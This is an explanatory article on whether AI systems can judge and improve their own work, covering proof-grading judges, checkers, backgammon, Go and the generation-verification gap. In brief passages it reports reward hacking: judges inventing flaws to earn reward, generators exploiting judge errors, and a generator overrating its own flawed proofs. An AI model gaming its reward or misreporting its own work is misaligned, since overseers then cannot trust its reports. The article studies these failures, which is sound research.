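# Can an AI system judge its own work and improve by that judgment?

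## What does it mean for a machine to judge its own work?

Self-evaluation is an AI system's assessment of the quality of its own outputs, usually to improve those outputs or the system itself. For example, a program might write a mathematical proof, mark it and learn from the mark. The idea is about as old as the field. Alan Turing described a machine that rewrites its own instructions in 1947. Research in this area is very active. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems from 2024 to 2026, about three quarters of them published in 2026.

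Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Without an evaluator, nothing distinguishes improvement from mere change. So to assess a claim that a machine has improved by its own judgment, we need to know where its standard of "good" came from.

The *generator* produces candidate outputs, and the *judge* scores or accepts them. *Self-evaluation* here means that the same model, or copies of it, fills both roles. An *outside check* is a test whose result does not depend on the model's judgment, such as whether a program runs, who won a game, or what mark a human examiner gave.

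### Language models and how they learn

Most of these systems are large language models. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). To write a reply, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this process, called *sampling*, the same prompt can yield a different reply each time. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) therefore treats a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over whole responses. A judge needs this variety because there is no point in judging when there is only one answer to choose from.

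The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers in the model, called *weights*, which training adjusts. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) describes the usual stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next in a huge collection of internet text. Supervised *fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on examples of a particular task. In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead produces its own outputs, each output receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable.

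In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the training text already contains the right continuation. In reinforcement learning, someone or something has to judge text that may never have existed before. The procedure does not specify who or what the judge should be, so it could be the model itself.

### Four proofs and one loop

A full loop of self-evaluation has four steps: produce, judge, select, and update. For example, a model asked to prove that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even might start by writing four proofs.

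- Proof A multiplies out five examples and declares the matter settled.
- Proof B asserts that one of the two numbers must be even, without giving a reason.
- Proof C takes the case where the first number is even and the case where it is odd, and finishes both.
- Proof D does the same with a slip in the algebra.

The model now acts as judge, on a scale where 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with small errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. It gives A a 0, B a 0.5, C a 1 and D a 0.5, and selects C. If the user only wants a proof, the process can stop there, with the model unchanged. In an update, training also changes the model's weights. One common rule compares each score with the group's average, here 0.5. Training then makes proofs like C, which scored above the average, more probable and proofs like A, which scored below it, less probable. B and D equal the average,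 so the rule doesn't push their probability up or down.

The arithmetic does not depend on whether the mathematics is correct. If the judge had given A the 1, the same rule would have trained the model to argue from five examples.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek ran a loop of this kind, with the same three-level scale and type of update. They trained the judge first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. The judge then earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's mark and s′ is the judge's, so a 0.5 for a proof that the expert had marked 1 earned half the reward. But a judge could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low mark and inventing the flaws. So they used expert marks again to train a further check on whether the flaws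 the judge named were really there. Adding this check raised the average quality of the judge's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, by the check's own scoring. The judge's marks became the generator's reward only after this step.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the proofs, so the score came from an outside check. The search took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 separate analyses of each proof.

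### Confidence, revision and training

People use "self-evaluation" for at least three activities, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

A model can state how confident it is in its work. For example, it might give proof C a 90 per cent probability of being correct and leave the proof unchanged. These estimates should be *calibrated*, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Of a hundred answers given a 90 per cent probability, about ninety should be correct.

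A model can also revise its work. It rereads proof B, finds that a reason is missing and writes a better version. This is called *self-correction*. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may leave out the same reason if it gets the same problem again. Chen and colleagues sort methods partly by how long their gains last, and they put revised outputs at the bottom because those gains end with the task.

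In *self-rewarding training*, a model scores its own work, and those scores serve as the rewards that change its weights. Both the gains and the mistakes carry over to later problems.

Shao and colleagues found that a model can have one of these abilities without another. When they asked their generator to write a proof and analyse it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separately trained judge easily found flaws. Yet the same generator could repair a proof once it had the judge's criticism. To encourage honest self-assessment, they gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-analysis a weight of 0.24. A generator that wrote a worthless proof earned nothing if it claimed full marks, but could earn up to 0.24 if it correctly described what was wrong. The judge decided which descriptions were correct, so "honest" here means agreeing with the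 judge.

### Where the standard comes from

Whichever of these activities is at issue, the verdict has to answer to something. There are four main candidates.

| Source of the standard | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule or an environment | A proof checker, a program's tests, the result of a chess game | Exists only for some tasks; tests can pass a faulty program |
| Human labels | A mathematician's mark on a proof | Slow and costly; limited by what the marker can follow |
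| A judge trained on human labels | A model that has learned to predict such marks | Only as good as its training; a generator can learn to exploit its errors |
| The model's own current opinion | The probability that the model gives to its own answer | Favours whatever the model already tends to produce |

The third row includes *reward models*, the usual way to express human preferences as a number. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses to give higher scores to responses people would probably prefer.

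Chen and colleagues rank the automatic standards by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, because they are built never to accept a false proof, followed by program tests, learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence. The more reliable standards apply to fewer kinds of work. A proof checker can't judge a short story, for example, while a model's confidence can be applied to anything. In the papers surveyed, the loops with the strongest demonstrated improvement use standards from the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, which seems right given that a single annotator classified the papers.

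*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines an example from the bottom of the ranking, training with no separate judge, in which each token's reward is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it. A token with a probability of 0.9 receives about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 receives about −2.3. Choosing the most predictable word every time is the surest way to get a high total, so the training drifts towards trivial text. An apt word is penalised as much as a foolish one if they are equally improbable. The paper's proposed remedy corrects the reward by comparing a model specialised in good examples of the desired kind of writing with a general model, which brings in a standard from the examples.

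### How much of the "self" is the machine's own

Even the judgment in the fourth row of the table is not entirely self-contained, because a language model's probabilities come from text that people wrote, including reviews, corrections, marked exercises and arguments about what counts as a good proof. When the model rates proof C above proof A, it applies a preference it learned from mathematicians. Its current opinion is its own in the sense that nobody else takes part when it judges.

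Researchers use the word "self" loosely. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) explicitly allow a loop to include outside components such as teacher models, program tests or reward models, provided that it runs without continuous human supervision. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In the first, a person reviews each change. The second uses an automatic signal in place of that review, and people audit the outcome. The third has no human review. Nearly everything in their survey is of the second kind.

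DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that the degrees of self-evaluation can overlap. In the final experiments, one model wrote the proofs and judged them, which is self-evaluation in the strict sense. But people had written the marking scheme, and the model had learned to judge from marks supplied by experts. People have long disagreed about whether a judgment based on a standard learned from humans counts as the machine's own.

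### Lovelace's objection and Turing's pupil

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To caution against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In the same note she described a calculation in which the engine would, at certain points, test whether a result was zero and then either store the number it had just found or continue computing. The engine would have acted on its own result, using a test that Lovelace had supplied.

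Turing (1950) gave several replies to the objection. One was that nobody can be certain that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. Another was that machines often surprised him, because people do not immediately see every consequence of the instructions they write. He expected a critic to answer that the surprise was a creative act on his part and reflected no credit on the machine, and he did not claim to have refuted this. The reply about surprise shows that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee, but it leaves open whether the machine can tell a good surprise from a bad one, as self-evaluation requires.

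Turing had come close to this point three years earlier, in a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was then designing. University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his life, places the lecture at Burlington House in London and lists it as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Copeland (2004) reprints the text in *The Essential Turing*. Turing told his audience that he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience", and asked them to imagine a machine whose instructions could sometimes modify themselves. Over time, the instructions might change beyond recognition while the machine still produced the kind of results its makers wanted, but more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

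He thought that self-modification supplied the mechanism but was not enough by itself. The machine also needed contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards, and he suggested chess because the opponent's moves would provide that contact automatically. The same lecture describes a simpler kind of self-checking. Mathematicians would choose equations that ought to hold if all was well, and so decide what counted as correct. Programmers would have the computer test these equations as it ran, and if one failed, the computer would stop and display which one.

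Turing discussed training machines by reward and punishment in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, and again in the 1950 paper, where he proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. A punishment signal would make the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely to recur. He noted that these definitions don't assume the machine has feelings. Reinforcement learning still works on the principle of reward and punishment.

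He also saw the weakness of teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem through yes-or-no guesses, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. So he wanted "unemotional" channels too, such as a language for giving the machine orders. He defined the learning process as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", which he did not specify. Modern self-evaluation fits this definition rather well.

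### Why developers let models grade models

Human feedback has since become the bottleneck, and Yang and colleagues give two reasons. Expert marking is expensive and hard to scale, and as models approach human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them further. The cost is already clear. The second reason is more of a forecast, and it will hold sooner in some fields than in others.

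Shao and colleagues found that marking proofs took longer as the problems grew harder and the errors subtler, so they had people review flaws that the judge had flagged instead of searching for them. Then they automated the review. The judge analysed each proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if a majority of second-level checks confirmed it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest mark were confirmed, the proof received that mark. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to a human. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and the team report that its marks agreed well with those of experts.

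Having AI systems judge their own work appeals to the people responsible for overseeing them, because reading all of that work closely would take a great many people. Chen and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Their survey also cites earlier research in which model judges agreed with human judges about 80 per cent of the time, a finding that did much to make model grading respectable. But agreement can only be measured where there are human verdicts to compare with. When work is too difficult for people to mark, an overseer who accepts the model's verdict needs some other reason to believe it.

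## How does learning from reward differ from learning from self-evaluation?

A system that learns from reward changes in response to an outcome, such as winning a game or passing a test, while one that learns from self-evaluation changes in response to its own assessment of its work. The two overlap in programs that keep a running estimate of how well they are doing, which researchers have built since the 1950s because rewards often arrive late. That estimate is a form of self-evaluation, but training corrects it when events show it to be wrong.

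### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that improved its own evaluation of board positions. The program could not follow every line to the end of the game, so it usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces and the freedom to move. The program then worked backwards to the current position, assuming that it would pick its best move and that the opponent would pick the reply that was worst for the program. This gave the current position a second score, based on looking ahead.

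Samuel wanted the program to adjust the weights by itself, but the only measure of a good position was the scoring formula he was trying to improve. He reasoned that the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks, so he had the program use a score from looking ahead to correct its quick score for a position. The program saved the quick score and compared it, one turn later, with the score from looking ahead. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If the quick score was 4 and the later score was 10, delta was 6, and the quick score was probably too low. The program would then shift weight towards the features that had counted in the position's favour and away from those that had counted against it.

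This comparison can't be the only standard for judging a formula. A useless formula that gave every position the same score would agree perfectly with its own look-ahead, so delta would always be zero.

Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage in his checkers program himself and did not let the program change it. He wrote that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

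The program also used game results. During self-play it acted as two players. Alpha revised the weights in its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Beta came out ahead, Alpha received a black mark. After a certain number of black marks, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a drastic change meant to free Alpha from a formula that small adjustments could not improve.

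Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. In his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he described a much improved program that still could not beat checkers masters.

### The temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton (1988) classified Samuel's program as a *temporal-difference* method, one that learns from the difference between successive predictions. He proved that such methods converge to the correct predictions in some special cases.

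Let V(s) be the learner's estimate of the total reward it will collect from situation s onwards. It takes one step, receives a reward r (often zero) and reaches a new situation, s′. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. It can be 1 in a game where only the result matters. The first two terms, r + γV(s′), form a new estimate of the value of s, made one step later with more information. The last term, V(s), is the old estimate. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by δ times a fraction called the step size.

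For example, suppose a program values a position at 0.5 and its next move wins the game. The reward is 1, and V(s′) is 0 because no further reward can follow. So δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, V(s) rises by 0.05 to 0.55.

Suppose that in a later game the program reaches the same position from an earlier one that it values at 0.4. There is no reward for this step, so δ = 0 + 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15, and the program raises the earlier position's value to 0.415 without waiting for the game to end. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back to positions many moves before it. If the program wins from a position about seven times in ten, the position's value settles near 0.7.

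### Actor and critic

Many learning systems divide the work between an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates V. The critic's error, δ, trains both. When δ is positive, the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. A negative δ has the opposite effects. The actor therefore gets immediate feedback on each move, even if the real reward is hundreds of moves away. In the loop with four proofs, the group's average mark of 0.5 similarly served as the expected score against which to compare each proof.

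In these systems the actor is the generator and the critic is an inner judge. Most of the critic's corrections come from its own later estimates, so it needs real results to correct errors that those estimates share. Suppose a critic values every position at 0.9, including hopeless ones. In the middle of a game the calculated error is zero, since with γ = 1 each step gives 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If the program then loses, the last step gives 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the correction begins to spread back to earlier positions. Without real results, the critic could go on valuing every position at 0.9 forever.

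Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, showed how much a critic can learn from this single correction. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of a reinforcement learning textbook, describes how it worked. The program received a reward only when it won. For each roll of the dice, it considered about 20 ways to play and chose the one that led to the position its critic rated highest. The critic began with small random weights, so its first estimates were arbitrary, and early games could last thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After about 300,000 games against itself, TD-Gammon played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on extensive expert knowledge of backgammon.

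Later versions of the program, with added backgammon features and a search a few moves deep, came close to the best human players and perhaps passed them. Experts changed how they played certain openings as a result. The critic's evaluations were useless at first, but learning from wins and losses made them good enough to correct experts.

### AlphaGo Zero

In the game of Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from the moves of human experts. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

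AlphaGo Zero has one neural network that, given a position, outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its weights started out random, so the program began by playing random moves.

Before each move, the program ran 1,600 search simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation favoured moves that had led to good values so far and moves that the network had given a high probability but the search had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the network estimated its value, and the search averaged that estimate into the value of every move that led there. The search therefore visited good moves more and more often. Each move's share of the visits became its probability in a new set, π, which usually favoured much stronger moves than p did. The program chose its move from π.

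The game ended when both sides passed, when one side resigned, or at a limit of 722 moves. A fixed scoring rule then determined the winner, z, which was 1 for the side that had won and −1 for the side that had lost. Training adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity for positions from recent games:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term brings the value closer to the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.36. If the player lost, it is 1.96, and the correction is much larger. The second term brings the network's immediate move probabilities closer to those from the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but the search spent 60 per cent of its visits there, training raises the move's probability. The third term keeps the weights small, which helps prevent the network from memorising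 its games.

A new version of the network replaced the best version so far only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games between them. An equally strong version would do that by luck about one time in fifty.

Resignation could have led the program to learn from its own judgment instead of the game's result. To save computation, the program resigned when its estimate of its position fell below a threshold. If that estimate were too low, it would resign games it could have won and then learn that those positions were lost. So Silver and colleagues made it play one game in ten to the end, counted how often a player that would have resigned could have won, and set the threshold to keep that figure below 5 per cent.

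AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but had first learned from human games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves, which it did better than AlphaGo Zero's network. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself from scratch, was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours. Judging the two by how closely they matched expert moves would therefore have favored the weaker player.

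### In what sense did it judge itself?

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo "becomes its own teacher", which describes how the network learned moves better than how it learned values. It learned moves from a search that relied mostly on its own values, so it was learning to agree with its own slower judgment, much as Samuel's program had. It learned those values from the winner of each game. Search raised the larger network's playing strength from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. But the values were good only because the network learned them from game results, and a search guided by bad values would have taught it bad moves.

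The program produced its own games, opponents and evaluations of every position, but it had no influence over what counted as a win. Silver and colleagues list the complete rules, the grid and the board's symmetries among the knowledge they supplied. They also had to choose a scoring rule, because under the usual human rules the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. For training they used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a variant that avoids this problem. So even in Go, people had to define winning in a way that a computer could calculate in every case.

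AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a system can far surpass its makers by acting on its own evaluations if something reliable keeps correcting them, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without such correction. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning because every game ends, the computer can score it with very little computation, and the program can play millions more.

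### Four sources of reward for a language model

Most requests to a language model have no win rule. Developers have four main ways to supply the missing number.

A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses to predict which ones people will choose. In a common formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 73 per cent. If people choose B, training lowers a and raises b. Once trained, the model can score new responses without further human judgments.

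*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result in which a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human preferences, outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. It also points out that the method reduces each judgment to one number, so a reader's reason for preferring one text to another does not reach the generator. A reward model, like a critic, is a learned estimate of how good something is. But a critic is trained on the real reward throughout, while a reward model learns from a batch of human choices, and the generator may then move on to kinds of text that nobody compared.

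A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known one or runs its code against a set of tests. The reward might be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the closest thing a language model has to the result of a game. But checking only the final answer gives a derivation with two algebra errors that cancel out the same reward as a sound one. Formal mathematics allows a stricter test because a proof checker examines each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and produced a hundred million more by interacting with such a checker. It went on to perform at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

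A separate AI model can also judge the output, often by scoring it against written criteria. It can score essays and advice as well as arithmetic. Tayal and colleagues report an experiment in which criticism from a separately trained model improved reasoning more than the generator's criticism of itself. But the two models may not be fully independent. If both learned the same misconception from the same internet text, the judge will approve the mistake. Tayal and colleagues describe this problem in work where several models debate an answer, and models that share a bias tend to agree with one another without getting any closer to the truth.

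In self-evaluation, the generator or a copy of it supplies the reward. This differs from using an ordinary critic, as in AlphaGo Zero or TD-Gammon, where the learner estimated V(s) and V(s′) but r came from the game. If the model also supplies r, every quantity on the right-hand side of the formula for δ is the model's own estimate. Training can still make the model more consistent, which is useful when its separate judgments contain different errors, but nothing in the calculation can show that a consistent judgment is false. Tayal and colleagues similarly argue that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its self-criticism can't identify what is missing.

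| Source of reward | What it can be wrong about | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human preferences | Responses unlike those that people compared; merits and faults that the raters missed | New human comparisons of the generator's current outputs |
| Verifiable reward | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer; cases that the tests omit; mistakes in the answer key | More tests, a corrected key, or a check of each step |
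| Separate AI judge | Work beyond its own knowledge; mistakes that it shares with the generator | Expert marks or verifiable results on a sample of the same work |
| The model's own verdict | Anything that the model consistently believes and that is false | Nothing within the loop; someone has to add an outside check |

All four can also reward a generator for exploiting their errors, and intensive training makes this more likely. I would argue that the right-hand column matters more than the middle one, because every judge makes mistakes and they can't be corrected unless something reveals them.

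### The case for rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton think the field has relied too much on human opinion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an AI system's proposed treatment plan or experiment before anyone has tried it. The score measures what the expert expects to happen, so an agent trained on such scores cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

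They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from their measured strength. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who approves the recipe is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

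Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment to illustrate how an agent can inherit people's errors. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People reached each later way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Without such contact with the world, even a sophisticated agent would become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

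The Go results support part of Silver and Sutton's argument that human judgment imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", since the player that copied experts lost to the one that learned from winning. But the ceiling is probably higher than that phrase suggests. DeepSeekMath-V2's judge learned from mathematicians' marks, and the finished model still outscored the best human on the Putnam. People can often recognise a good proof they could not have found. Human judgment limits a system to what people can recognise as good, which may be well beyond what they can produce. It does most harm where experts confidently reject something that would work.

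Physics World reported that Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving a system existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn for itself. He has also started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns entirely from experience, with no pretraining. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announced that their investment firm, Sequoia, was backing the company. Their announcement is an investor's statement of ambition, and the idea still needs a result outside games on the scale of AlphaGo Zero's.

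### Tasks with no such reward

One objection to learning from grounded rewards is that much valuable work has none. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difficulty when they explain why earlier reinforcement learning did not spread beyond simulations. Games are closed problems with one precise reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". They answer that the world is full of signals to learn from, including cost, error rates, exam results, sales and likes.

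Even with many signals available, it can be unclear which ones matter. A rising step count may mean that a user is getting fitter, or that they are walking on an injured foot. Some signals also change too slowly, or are too remote from the system's actions, for it to learn much from them. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for a system that works on global warming, but a single experiment would have no detectable effect on those levels, and a useful discovery might take decades to affect them.

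Silver and Sutton propose to solve this with a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would combine signals according to the user's goal, then adjust the combination when the user reported dissatisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could thus direct a large amount of learning from measurements. This division of labour seems sensible, and it means that harmful rewards could often be corrected along the way, though Silver and Sutton say it does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that powerful future systems may learn in roughly this way, but strongly disputes that anyone already knows, even in outline, how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare.

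The proposal also still relies on human judgment, because the user decides whether the system is measuring the right things instead of marking each action. Samuel made the same kind of decision when he decided that having more pieces was good. This works for fitness, where people can usually tell eventually whether they feel better, but it is harder for advice whose consequences the user will never see.

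*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees that measured results can reveal errors that imitation cannot, but argues that people learn a great deal from one another through language, and that a theory centred on reward leaves this out. A comment such as "the second step assumes what you are trying to prove" contains far more information than a low score. Turing wanted "unemotional" channels of communication, in addition to reward and punishment, for the same reason.

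For some work, even a complete record of the consequences would not provide a standard for judging its quality. A publisher can count how many copies of a short story it sells, and a system could learn to raise that number, but a reader has to read the story to judge whether it is good.

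## Why would judging an answer be easier than producing it?

Judging an answer is often easier than producing it because the judge has less to find. Discovering that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but anyone given the two factors can check them by multiplying. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning similarly. A model producing a solution has to find a chain of deductions that leads from the question to the answer, while a model judging one only has to check that the steps it is given follow from each other.

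It is less obvious why this would help a model judge its own answers, since the same weights that reject an answer also produced it. Part of the explanation is that a model writes token by token, so it may start with a bad approach in the first line and reach a contradiction only in the tenth. When it judges the answer, it has the whole text as input. Self-evaluation can help only if the model can use information like this, which bears on whether the answer is right but was not used in writing it.

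### Filtering answers

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers to a question and 60 are right. A judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, or 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those 66 has an 82 per cent chance of being right, compared with 60 per cent without the judge, although the generator is no better than before.

Now suppose the judge also accepts 90 per cent of the wrong answers. It accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so 60 per cent of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before judging. The judge still approves nearly all the right answers, but an answer it approves is no more likely to be right than any other the generator produces.

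The accuracy of the accepted answers depends on the ratio between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, not on strictness in itself. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 30 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones passes 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 82 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A more lenient judge with the same three-to-one ratio would reach the same accuracy, because either judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by three, from 60 to 40 up to 180 to 40.

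### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this gain a general definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a generator f produces, according to an outside check. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight w, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new distribution, f[w]. The *generation-verification gap* is

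gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In the example above, the gap is 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22 with the first judge and zero with the second. In self-evaluation, f and g are the same model.

The definition implies that, for a single question, the gap equals the covariance between the weights and the true quality of the answers, divided by the average weight. So the judge helps if it tends to give better answers higher weights, and does harm if it tends to give them lower ones. The covariance is taken over the answers this generator writes, so a judge that is excellent at spotting errors the generator never makes can still have a gap of zero.

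A generator that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its rare errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also compute a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example, the gain is 0.22 out of a possible 0.40, so the relative gap is about 55 per cent.

Improvement requires more than a useful judge. The generator's answers must also vary in quality, and if the aim is a better model and not just a better answer, training must reproduce the filtered distribution. Song and colleagues warn that training can also raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to its judgment, for example by teaching it to format answers as a benchmark requires. Measuring the gap before any training avoids this confusion.

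### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which have had only pretraining, because later training might already include some self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers tried several ways of getting a verdict. In one, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score. They also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model repeatedly chose between two answers.

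On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, most medium-sized and large models gained a few percentage points. Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion weights answered 53.2 per cent of questions correctly, and filtering its answers by yes-or-no verdicts that came with a justification added 4.1 points. The version with 72 billion weights started at 74.6 per cent and gained 3.6 points, but its relative gap was 22 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the smaller model. With some ways of judging, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation. The trend is less secure outside base models, since it did not appear in two of the three families of instruction-tuned models that the researchers tested.

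Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves by judging their own work. Their three example models gained less than one point when they justified their verdicts. One-word verdicts gave erratic results. Qwen-2 with half a billion weights gained 4.6 points at one cut-off for accepting answers and lost 6.6 at another, which suggests that a gain can depend heavily on the choice of cut-off.

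Trivia questions showed almost no gap between judging an answer and producing it. On the Natural Questions benchmark, no model gained as much as one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either saw the fact in training or did not, so showing it a candidate answer adds little.

Only a few of the largest models gained appreciably from filtering their answers to 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, even though sudoku in its general form is a standard example of a problem that is much harder to solve than to check. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, while its filtered answers were right 25.8 per cent of the time. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights did slightly worse after filtering. Song and colleagues think that most models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in pretraining but little checking of sudoku, which could leave them unable to check a task that is easy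 to check in principle.

Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When models were trained on their own accepted answers, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. This is consistent with the idea that such training is mainly *sharpening*, which moves probability onto the outputs a model already rates highest.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers have used one name for at least three different things.

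A *factual* gap arises when a model can recognise an answer it can't recall. It may fail to name the capital of a country but correctly confirm it when asked. A *computational* gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as with sudoku. An *aesthetic* gap arises when someone can recognise quality they can't produce. Many people can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but can't write like him or explain how he did it. Similarly, language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they can't match it.

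Researchers can score answers to factual and computational questions against the truth, and they can trace factual knowledge to particular training sentences, but they have no comparable test for aesthetic judgments.

All three kinds assume that the judge has an answer to judge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a full list of acceptable answers in advance is itself a form of producing answers, so a model that has to write its own marking scheme may lose the advantage. The paper also discusses a contrary result from software testing, where models were better at writing checks for a program than at telling which of the checks they were given were correct. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge the "generative AI paradox", in which a model's ability to produce work seems to outpace its ability to judge it.

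### Learning an invented fact

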